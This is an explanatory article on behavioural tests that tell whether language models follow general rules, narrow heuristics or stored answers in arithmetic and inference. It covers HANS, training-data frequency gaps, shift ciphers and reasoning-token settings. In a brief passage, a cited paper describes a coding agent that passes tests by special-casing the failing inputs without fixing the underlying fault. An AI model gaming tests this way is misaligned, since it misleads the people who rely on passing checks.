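# How to tell from a language model's behavior whether it follows a general rule or many narrow heuristics

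## Rules, heuristics and stored answers

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, a punctuation mark, or all or part of a number. To produce a reply, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Instead of writing rules that turn text into probabilities, developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and feed it an enormous body of text (the training data). After each batch, they adjust the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The web pages, books and computer code in the training data contain many sums, so models learn to add without their developers deciding how they do it.

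A *direct answer* is one that a model gives without writing out intermediate steps or using a calculator or other tool. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) collected direct answers with prompts that contained only a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. For Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, such a prompt is four tokens long, because the model has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000. The model produces the answer, the fifth token, in one pass through the network, and the user sees none of the computation behind it.

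### Three ways to get 85

Suppose a model completes "47 + 38 =" with 85. It may be reproducing a *stored answer* from its training examples without computing anything. Worksheets and addition tables contain this exact line, and a large network could store the answers for all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. Storing every answer is no longer possible for six-digit numbers, because there are 810 billion ordered pairs and almost none of them have ever appeared in text.

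The model may instead combine patterns. A number in the upper forties plus a number in the upper thirties gives something between 80 and 90. A number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 gives a number ending in 5. Each of these is a *heuristic*, a narrow pattern that holds for some inputs and makes certain answers more likely. Neither is enough alone, but if the size pattern adds a little probability to every number from 80 to 90, and the ending pattern adds a little to 5, 15, 25 and so on, only 85 gets both increases, so it becomes the most likely answer. A *heuristic ensemble* is a larger collection of heuristics whose combined effects produce an answer, with no single procedure behind them. Nikankin and colleagues examined the internals of several open models and concluded that they do arithmetic roughly this way, using a "bag of heuristics".

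The model may instead add 47 and 38 the way children learn at school. Seven plus eight is 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. Four plus three plus the carried 1 is 8, so the answer is 85. Column addition is a *general algorithm*, or *rule* for short, meaning one procedure that gives the right answer for every valid input, however large or unfamiliar. Adding by counting up, 38 steps from 47 in this case, is also a rule, though a slow one. A model can follow a rule without understanding what numbers are. In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) distinguishes the ability to carry out arithmetic procedures from the ability to represent quantities, and points out that a system could run an algorithm perfectly while treating its inputs and outputs as meaningless symbols.

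A general rule, a set of heuristics and a stored answer can all produce 85, so the answer alone gives no reason to favor any of them. A hundred more correct two-digit sums would not help much, since a large enough table or a dense enough set of patterns would also get them right.

The three start to behave differently on larger numbers, such as 4,738 + 2,947. Column addition needs two more steps and gives 7,685. The model is unlikely to have stored the answer. Two heuristics like the ones above, say "between 7,600 and 7,700" and "ends in 5", leave ten candidates from 7,605 to 7,695. The ensemble can't narrow these down to one unless it also contains a pattern for the tens digit, which it may well. With enough patterns, an ensemble can cover some range of inputs completely and be as accurate as a rule within it.

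Wrong answers are ambiguous as well. A person who knows column addition will still forget a carry now and then, especially late in a long sum. A model could likewise be a *noisy rule-follower*, which runs the general algorithm but slips at some steps or runs out of resources. If the model answers 7,675 to the sum above, it may have computed every column and dropped the carry from the units. Or it may have found the right size and last digit, then picked the wrong one of the ten candidates that fit.

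### A network whose makers could not tell

Researchers ran into this problem well before chatbots existed. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM to predict the output of short Python programs. They also trained it to add two numbers of equal length. An LSTM is a kind of neural network that reads its input one character at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. When training always mixed some hard examples with the easy ones, the network added nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

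They then added a section headed "Critique", in which they argued that such a score does not show that the network had learned to add. Only perfect addition requires carrying, and there are simpler ways to add imperfectly. One is to add the digits column by column and ignore carries, which is right whenever no carry occurs (and gives 75 for 47 + 38). Another is to memorize every sum of two two-digit numbers, cut longer numbers into two-digit blocks, and add each pair of blocks separately. This works for 4,738 + 2,947, because 47 + 29 is 76 and 38 + 47 is 85, which gives 7,685. It fails for 4,768 + 2,947, because the right-hand blocks add up to 115. The method drops the extra hundred and gives 7,615 instead of 7,715.

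The block method's accuracy depends on how it is scored. On eight-digit numbers, it gets roughly four digits in five right, but the whole sum right only about one time in eight. Zaremba and Sutskever's 99% is a per-digit score, and they gave the network the correct earlier digits before it predicted each one. They warned that a network generating the whole answer would almost surely do worse. Even so, 99% is too high for either shortcut in its plain form, though not for a patchwork of heuristics that gets most carries right.

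Zaremba and Sutskever wrote that they could not say how heavily their network relied on memorization or how far its method was from the correct algorithm. They had kept the test sums out of the training set, so the network could not have answered them by recalling whole nine-digit problems. It could still have used stored answers for two-digit blocks, since a large set of nine-digit training sums contains every pair of blocks many times over. The training and test sums came from the same distribution, which they named as the obstacle. To find out, they wrote, one would have to create a big discrepancy between the training data and the test data, and they left that for later work.

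### Why the mechanism matters, and why test from outside

A test of 10,000 six-digit sums covers about one in every 81 million pairs. Success on the sample carries over to the untested pairs if the model follows a general rule, because the same procedure handles them all. If the model uses many narrow heuristics, success carries over only to the pairs those heuristics cover, and the score doesn't show which pairs those are. Someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs to know which it is, since the invoices will not stay within the range the test covered.

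Under Ni's definition, a model has the procedural half of numerical competence only if its arithmetic stays correct on inputs longer or larger than those in training. This demanding standard is useful for deciding whether to rely on a model, but it is too blunt to identify the mechanism, because a noisy rule-follower that runs out of space on a fifty-digit sum fails it just as an ensemble of heuristics does.

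Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of most of the strongest models, because the companies that own them sell access to the answers but keep the parameters private. Even when the parameters are public, inspecting a model is laborious. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of individual components, and then of individual neurons, to measure how much each contributed, and they had to treat each of the four arithmetic operators separately, even though the problems were only four tokens long. A *black-box test*, which uses only inputs and outputs, takes a few thousand queries and works on any model that can be queried.

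### Direct answers, written reasoning and tools

So far the model has answered directly. The strongest current systems mostly write out intermediate steps first, a practice known as chain of thought or reasoning, and many can also call tools such as a calculator or a program that runs code.

Writing out steps changes what a language model has to compute. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes these steps as a product of the same next-word prediction as any other text. But each step becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1" and then "4 + 3 + 1 = 8" needs only a small table of one-digit sums and a reliable way of going through the columns in order. Each line may be a stored answer even though the sequence of lines follows the rule for addition. The same model can therefore rely on heuristics when it answers directly and follow a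 rule when it writes out the steps.

A model's accuracy can change greatly depending on whether it answers directly or writes out its reasoning first. Around 2022, written steps raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the model Qwen-7B scored 23.1% on 800 GSM8K problems with direct answers and 91.1% with written reasoning. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, written reasoning lowered its score from 74.4% to 45.7%.

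Bare arithmetic shows a similar split, but only for some operations. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models did very well on addition, with or without much reasoning. On multiplication, division, exponentiation and standard deviations, no model scored above 60% without reasoning, where the score is roughly the share of significant digits that are correct before the first error. Models that did better used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

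When a model uses a tool, the arithmetic happens outside the network. If a calculator returns 7,685, the answer is evidence that the model called the calculator properly and copied the result, but not of how the network adds. Testers can leave tools out of the request, but with a closed model they have to trust the company about what happens behind the interface. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators and found no sign of calculator use in the models' reasoning. They still treated the scores of closed models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, as upper bounds.

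Getting a model to answer without reasoning first has become harder. According to the table in *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, in November 2026 a request to switch reasoning off returned an error on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, though the older Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted it. OpenAI rejected the equivalent setting on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but its *Using GPT-6* still listed GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as allowing it. Testers can therefore study some of the most capable systems only as a combination of network and written reasoning.

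Telling a model in the prompt not to reason is no substitute for turning reasoning off in the settings. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that, in the company's tests, it did not prevent the model's successor from reasoning at medium effort or above. Many of these models also decide for each request whether to reason and for how long. In a test that runs from easy sums to hard ones, a model may therefore answer the easy sums directly and use several thousand tokens of reasoning on the hard ones, so a flat accuracy curve may combine results from two different mechanisms.

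A tester can at least detect whether a model reasoned before answering. OpenAI returns a count of reasoning tokens with each response, and Claude's responses contain a marked block whenever the model has reasoned, even when the block's text is hidden. The tester cannot use the reasoning steps themselves as evidence, because Anthropic shows users a summary at most and OpenAI's interface does not return the raw reasoning. Discarding the answers that involved reasoning does not fix the test, because the remaining items are probably easier.

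The limit on output length should also be held constant. Reasoning tokens count toward it, so a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning may return no answer at all. If that is scored as an error, it looks like a failure on a hard input. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens in initial experiments with its reasoning models. A conclusion should come with the model and version, the reasoning setting, the available tools, the output limit, and whether it applies to the network's direct answers or to the whole system. The claim "this model adds by heuristics" is ambiguous on that last point, and the same model may get every sum right with reasoning switched on.

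## Writing down what each hypothesis predicts before testing

A test item is useful only if a model would answer it differently depending on whether it recalls a stored answer, applies a set of heuristics or follows a general rule. The tester has to work out the three predicted answers before running the model.

*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the problem as one of identification. If two systems get the same score but differ in some property, such as the strategy they use, the score does not identify that property. A behavioral test adds a second measurement that comes out differently whenever the property differs. In one example, two coding agents each fix a bug, and both fixes pass every test. One agent adds special cases for the inputs that used to fail, while the other repairs the underlying fault, so their edits differ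 in size and structure.

Cherep and colleagues want researchers to study AI agents the way behavioral scientists study animals and people, by observing them, changing their surroundings and interpreting their behavior. They don't want to replace benchmarks or research on models' internals. They argue that internal analysis can establish causes inside a system, but that its findings are hard to turn into descriptions that hold across tasks.

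### HANS and its three heuristics

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) contains a good test to copy. It studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The models learned the task from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labeled sentence pairs.

McCoy and colleagues began by naming three heuristics that could score well on MNLI without any real inference. The *lexical overlap* heuristic predicts "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The *subsequence* heuristic does so when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, and the *constituent* heuristic when it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. They had reason to expect a model to learn these heuristics, because 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data supported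 the overlap heuristic and only 261 contradicted it.

McCoy and colleagues then wrote templates for sentence pairs, including pairs on which the heuristics fail. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", although the words are the same, and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, so the test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that a model could not reject a pair just because the second sentence sounded absurd.

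BERT, a language model from Google that was then among the best at this task, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, where guessing would give 50%, it scored as follows:

| Heuristic | Accuracy where the heuristic is right | Accuracy where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The scores far below 50% are the strongest evidence for the overlap heuristic. A model that found the sentences too hard would guess and get about half of them right. BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, as the heuristic predicts.

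People found HANS harder than MNLI too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so the heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's score rose to 100% on all six parts of the test. BERT could have learned to infer, or it could have learned only the templates, so they left some templates out of the added data to check. BERT still got 100% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, but 0% on pairs in which a passive sentence does entail its active version. The added data still contained passive sentences with the opposite label, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to answer "no" to any passive sentence, so it may have replaced one heuristic with another.

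Two later papers complicate the original result. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compared HANS with non-entailed pairs from MNLI that also share most of their words. Models scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and "probably", so unfamiliar grammar may account for part of the failure. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that BERT models with similar ordinary test accuracy scored between 0% and 66% on the swapped pairs, so a conclusion about one trained copy may not hold for another.

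### What later models do

BERT still fails on HANS after ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), it averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three parts where the heuristics give the wrong answer. More recent models do better. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82% for GPT-4o on HANS as a whole, against 52% for BERT, and cites an earlier result of 75% for ChatGPT-3.5.

The overall HANS score is a poor guide here because a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. GPT-4o's 82% could mean 82% on both halves, or 100% where the heuristics give the right answer and 64% where they don't. When Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a diagram-like summary of each sentence's meaning, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They traced both changes to the model answering "no" more often when given the summaries.

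Other tests suggest that newer models still use shortcuts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MNLI with the nouns deleted from the sentences. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. Some pairs can still be solved without nouns, but a model that compared the meanings of whole sentences should have lost more performance than these models did. The extra performance they kept could come from shortcuts in the remaining words or from memory of the test, which is public.

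On other tasks, the evidence favors a general rule. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored 14 models' answers against whether a conclusion follows logically and, separately, against whether it is plausible. Six models scored above 95% on logic. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% on logic and only about 52% on plausibility, whereas a model that accepted whatever sounded true would score high on plausibility and much lower on logic.

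Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) used a design much like HANS in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. They showed models up to eight examples of statements turned into questions. Every example fit both the correct English procedure, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect one, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Most of the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models did well on test sentences where both procedures gave the same question, but their scores varied widely on sentences where only the correct procedure worked. Models with more code in their training data generalized better.

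In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) write that "Today's language models do not rely purely on shallow heuristics." They grant that earlier networks learned heuristics such as moving the first auxiliary. But they cite later work in which models trained on the same data with a different objective learned the correct procedure, and experiments that found grammatical structure inside models and changed it to see how the output changed. They also acknowledge that models sometimes get this structure wrong.

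The evidence supports the claim as worded. The word "purely" allows for models that use a rule on some inputs and heuristics on others. The claim is about grammar, so it doesn't show how a model does addition.

### What four candidates predict

For arithmetic, the tester starts with four candidates: stored answers, a heuristic ensemble, a noisy rule-follower and an exact rule. They make different predictions for direct answers on six kinds of test:

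| Test | Stored answers | Heuristic ensemble | Noisy rule-follower | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common versus rare numbers | Right on common sums, wrong on most rare ones | Accuracy falls as numbers get rarer | Little change | No change |
| One convention changed, such as adding in base 9 | Familiar base-10 answers | Sharp fall, often to base-10 answers | Some extra slips, if the rule covers other bases | All correct, if the rule covers other bases |
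| Inputs longer than any in training | Immediate failure | Failure soon after the training lengths, though the first and last digits may be right | Gradual decline as steps add up | All correct |
| A region held out of training | Failure across the region | Failure where patterns from outside give too little support | About as accurate as elsewhere | All correct |
| Types of error | Answers to similar sums from training | Wrong answers that fit some patterns, such as the right size and last digit | Slips at single steps, such as a dropped carry | No errors |
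| Equivalent questions, such as 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 | Right only on forms that occurred in training | Frequent disagreement in a consistent direction | Occasional disagreement in no consistent direction | Full agreement |

The exact rule is the easiest hypothesis to reject, because one repeatable error is enough. If a model correctly answers many sums too long to have appeared in text, we can rule out stored answers. The ensemble and the noisy rule-follower are much harder to tell apart, because they can give the same right answers and the same wrong ones. Failing the base-9 test doesn't rule out an exact rule, because the model's rule could work only in base 10.

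Writing down predictions before testing matters because both hypotheses can otherwise be made to fit almost any result. If a model fails on sums with many carries, someone who favors the heuristics hypothesis can say it had no heuristic for them, and if it succeeds, they can say it had one. Someone who favors the general rule can explain any failure as a slip.

### How far a result should move the odds

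Suppose a tester expects a model that uses heuristics to lose at least 20 points of accuracy on rare numbers with probability 0.8, and a noisy rule-follower to do so with probability 0.2. The drop appears. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of this result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

likelihood ratio = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

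A tester who began with even odds now has odds of 4 to 1 in favor of heuristics, or an 80% probability if these are the only two possibilities. A tester who began at 4 to 1 in favor of the rule now has even odds. If the drop had not appeared, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.8, and even odds would have moved to 4 to 1 in favor of the rule.

A result can fit a hypothesis very well and still provide almost no evidence for it over a rival. If a dense ensemble of heuristics would get all 100 two-digit sums right with probability 0.9, and a noisy rule-follower would do so with probability 0.85, a perfect score favors the ensemble by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06.

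The probabilities are partly a matter of judgment, unless a heuristic is precise enough to compute them exactly. Zaremba and Sutskever's method of adding numbers in two-digit blocks takes a few lines of code, so a tester can run it on the test items and see which items it gets wrong. The overlap heuristic would likewise score 0% on HANS's swapped pairs. For an ensemble of unknown heuristics, the tester should try a range of values. If the 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio lies between 2.5 and 4.5. Multiplying the ratios from several tests is valid only if the results are independent under each hypothesis.

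### Competence and performance

The probability of failure under a noisy rule is especially hard to judge because a model can have the rule and fail for some other reason. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. English speakers know the grammar of a sentence with several nested clauses, but they lose track of it because they run out of working memory. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they know something about gravity, so they probably drop their toys because of poor motor control.

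A language model with a general rule for addition can still get sums wrong. It may lose track of the carries in a fifty-digit sum, reach its output limit before the last digit, or misread the instruction to work in base 9. The required answer format can also cause errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that could not answer a test question in the required format but may still have shown the ability in the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

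According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers tend to apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in only one direction. They readily suspect that a model scored well without competence, as a student can by cheating, but rarely ask whether a model scored badly despite being competent, as a student can by panicking.

Taken too far, though, this argument would excuse every failure, so each excuse should be treated as a prediction. If the output limit caused the errors, raising it should remove them. Firestone describes a failure that remained after such checks. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out differences in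 eyesight, so he concluded that the difference between people and networks was deep.

BERT failed on HANS for a different reason. An earlier study had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but that training on MNLI had not shown it clearly how to use that information for inference. A model can therefore have much of the information needed to follow a rule and still rely on heuristics.

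Several controls follow:

- Include ordinary items on which the heuristic and the rule agree. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did poorly even on these in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, so their other errors are weak evidence about which procedure they used.
- Check that the model understands the instructions before changing the task. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), models first translated formal rules into plain English and back. Most did so almost perfectly, so misreading the notation could not explain most of their later failures.
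- Use as many items on which the heuristic is right as items on which it is wrong, and report the two scores separately. Check also whether the model favors one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 65% of MNLI pairs, up from 38%. On raw accuracy, it would seem to have kept 22% of its above-chance performance instead of 49%.
- Use words and constructions that the model has met often. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.
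- Keep the wording and the number of examples the same across conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites evidence that incidental demands of a task can hide an ability.
- Record the probabilities of the possible answers if the interface provides them, since they can differ from what the model says when asked.
- Repeat the test on more than one version of the model, because similar ordinary scores can hide very different behavior.

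## Testing whether accuracy follows training-data frequency

Column addition takes the same steps for 24 + 18 as for 23 + 18, but people write 24 more often than 23. A model that does better with 24 may be using stored answers or heuristics instead of column addition. Testing this requires counting how often each number occurs in the training data, which most developers keep private.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used models from EleutherAI, a research group that published its training data. The main one was GPT-J-6B, which has six billion parameters and learned from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents. Their procedure had five steps:

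1. They counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile.
2. They paired first numbers below 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 questions per operation, such as "What is 23 times 18?"
3. They put up to 16 solved examples before each question and averaged the results over five random choices of examples.
4. They ranked the first numbers by their count in the Pile and worked out GPT-J's accuracy on each.
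5. They subtracted the accuracy on the rarest numbers from the accuracy on the most common ones. The difference is the *frequency gap*:

frequency gap = accuracy on the most common 10% of terms − accuracy on the rarest 10%

They also tested conversions between units of time, ranking each number by how often it occurs within five words of the starting unit, such as "12" near "years".

| Task | Accuracy, two examples | Gap, two examples | Accuracy, eight examples | Gap, eight examples |
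|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Years to months | 21.8% | 58.0 points | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 points | 99.6% | 0 points |

A gap of 77.6 points means GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right when the first number was among the most common, and at most 22.4% when it was among the rarest. OpenAI had earlier argued that GPT-3 was not just recalling sums, because phrases like "NUM1 plus NUM2" rarely appeared in its training data. Razeghi and colleagues replied that accuracy followed a much simpler statistic, how often a single number appeared in the training data.

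Converting decades to years is the exception. The model only has to put a zero after the number, and Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the task is simple enough for it to generalize, although they may also have counted the wrong terms. The accuracy gap was 38.8 points with two examples in the prompt, 2.9 with four and zero with eight, while the training data stayed the same. Some of the gap with two examples must therefore have come from GPT-J failing to infer the task from the examples, rather than from being unable to do the conversion.

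A gap is also hard to interpret when accuracy is very high or very low. Near 100%, any gap must be small. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 1.6% of additions right, so the gap could not have been more than about 16 points even if every correct answer had involved one of the most common numbers. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and write that even a gap of zero would probably not be enough to demonstrate reasoning.

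### Common numbers are also easy numbers

People write small numbers more often than large ones. The ten most common numbers below 100 probably include most of the single digits, and 3 × 18 is easier than 87 × 18 by almost any method. Column multiplication takes more steps for 87 than for 3, so a model that follows the rule but makes occasional errors has more chances to make one. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 are also both common and easy. In many models, a long or rare number also takes up more tokens, which can cause other errors.

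A noisy rule-follower could therefore have a large frequency gap without being sensitive to frequency. The gap would probably be larger in multiplication than in addition, because the size of the numbers affects the difficulty of multiplication more. GPT-J's gap is also larger in multiplication.

Razeghi and colleagues report one comparison between numbers of nearly the same size. GPT-J was more than 20 points more accurate on multiplications starting with 24 than on those starting with 23. But 24 = 2 × 12 and 23 is prime, so 24 may be easier for some reason other than frequency, and one pair of numbers isn't enough to show whether accuracy follows frequency.

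A better method is to compare common and rare numbers of the same size. Suppose a tester asks 100 multiplication questions with common first numbers and 100 with rare ones, and gets the following invented results:

| First number | Common | Rare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 76 of 80 right (95%) | 9 of 10 right (90%) | 5 points |
| Two digits | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 27 of 90 right (30%) | 10 points |
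| All questions | 84 of 100 right (84%) | 36 of 100 right (36%) | 48 points |

The overall gap is 48 points, but it shrinks to 5 or 10 points among numbers of the same length. Most of the overall gap arises because 80 of the common questions have a one-digit first number and only 10 of the rare ones do. The remaining gaps could be chance, since one more correct answer would have brought the rare one-digit numbers to 100%. If the true accuracies are 40% and 30%, a tester needs about 350 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Common and rare questions should also be matched more closely than in this table, because two-digit numbers run from 10 to 99. They should have the same number of carries and tokens too.

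McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, matched the sizes of common and rarer numbers more closely. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the letters or words in lists of up to 100 items. They picked numbers that were at least twice as common in web text as nearby numbers, and compared each with the two numbers below it and the two above, so the common and rarer numbers had the same average size. Both models counted much more accurately when the right answer was the common number.

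This shows that size alone did not cause the effect, but not what did. GPT-4 correctly answered 30 when asked to count a list of 30 letters, then also answered 30 for a list of 29. A model that can't count well and guesses a common number will be right more often when the correct answer is common. To distinguish such guessing from better counting, a tester has to vary the frequency of the answer separately from the frequency of everything else.

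### Rare tasks, unlikely answers and unlikely questions

McCoy and colleagues made this separation. They reasoned that because a language model is trained to predict the next word of Internet text, probability should affect its performance even on tasks with exactly one right answer. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. They expected a smaller effect when the question is unlikely text.

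Their main example was the shift cipher, in which the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" People on online forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. GPT-4 answered directly and scored as follows:

| What varied | Comparison | Accuracy on the more frequent kind | Accuracy on the less frequent kind |
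|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decoding a shift of 3 or a shift of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 into an ordinary or a scrambled sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Question | Encoding an ordinary or a scrambled sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

The task comparison covered all 25 possible alphabet shifts. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of them and below 3% on the other 22. The right answers were the same 100 news sentences for every shift, so the likelihood of the answer could not explain the difference. Greater difficulty could not explain it either, because GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but 2% on a shift of 2. Accuracy did not follow frequency as well among the three common shifts. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on the other two. OpenAI has not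 released GPT-4's training data, so C4 is a stand-in and its counts may be wrong for that model.

They ran similar controls on other tasks:

- **Sorting.** GPT-4 sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse with 32%. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well in both (82% and 80%).
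- **Applying a formula.** GPT-4 scored 33% when multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and 0% when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Both formulas received the same inputs, so their answers differed. When McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that made the answers the same, GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%.

To vary the probability of the answer, they took real sentences, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They checked that the coded versions of the original and altered sentences, which were the model's input, were about equally improbable. The same manipulation lowered GPT-4's accuracy at reversing the order of a list of words from 97% to 53%, even though the correct answer to that task seems clear.

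Unlikely questions had less effect. They made no significant difference to GPT-4 in reversing words, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms. But when GPT-4 had to give the birthdays of public figures, its accuracy fell from 99% for the people mentioned most online to 23% for those mentioned least. A model can only recall a birthday, because no procedure derives it from a name. McCoy and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to how likely the question is suggests a model is recalling cases one by one. For example, GPT-4 may have encoded rot-13 partly by remembering the coded forms of particular words.

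Razeghi and colleagues mostly varied how common the numbers in the question were. This probably changed how common the answer was too, since two common numbers often have a common product. When they ranked multiplications by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, GPT-J's accuracy gap between frequent and rare problems rose from 77.6 to 89.9 points. A tester can control for the answer's frequency by comparing questions that have the same answer, such as 4 × 18 and 3 × 24.

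### Frequency effects in reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests on it. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy was 47% for the least likely answers and 92% for the most likely ones.

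The model did about as well on rare versions of five tasks as on common ones, but its scores were so high that a difference might not have shown. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to sort words that all began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded text whose letters were shifted by 12 about as well as text shifted by 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did worse with the shift of 12 when the answer was unlikely.

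The number of reasoning tokens can show a difference that a tester would miss by looking only at accuracy. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% when it had to join the first letters of words and 99.9% when it had to join the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters. Token counts are also ambiguous, though, because a system that follows a rule may spend longer checking an unfamiliar case.

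*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better instructions for a whole task. On shift ciphers, its instructions helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its low setting. If a model can decode a rare shift once it has the steps, it can carry out much of the procedure, and it failed earlier partly because it didn't find the procedure on its own.

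### Why a noisy rule-follower also favors likely answers

A model that gets likely answers right more often may seem to be guessing rather than following a rule. But a system that is unsure of its own computation has good reason to take likelihood into account, as people do when they read bad handwriting. McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction about answers from this idea, using Bayes' rule:

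P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

Here P(question | answer) measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and P(answer) is how likely that answer is as a piece of English. An exact decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so P(answer) can't change the result. If the decoder is slightly inexact, several answers have a nonzero fit, and those with a higher P(answer) gain an advantage.

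One test sentence ended in "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose a model runs the correct procedure and is nearly sure that the last letter is "l", giving it a weight of 0.9 against 0.01 for "n". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in that place. Then:

odds of "owl" against "own" = (0.9 / 0.01) × (1 / 1,000) = 0.09

The model would give "own" a probability of about 92%, even though its decoding favored the right letter. If it had given "n" a weight of only 0.00001, the odds would have favored "owl" by 90 to 1.

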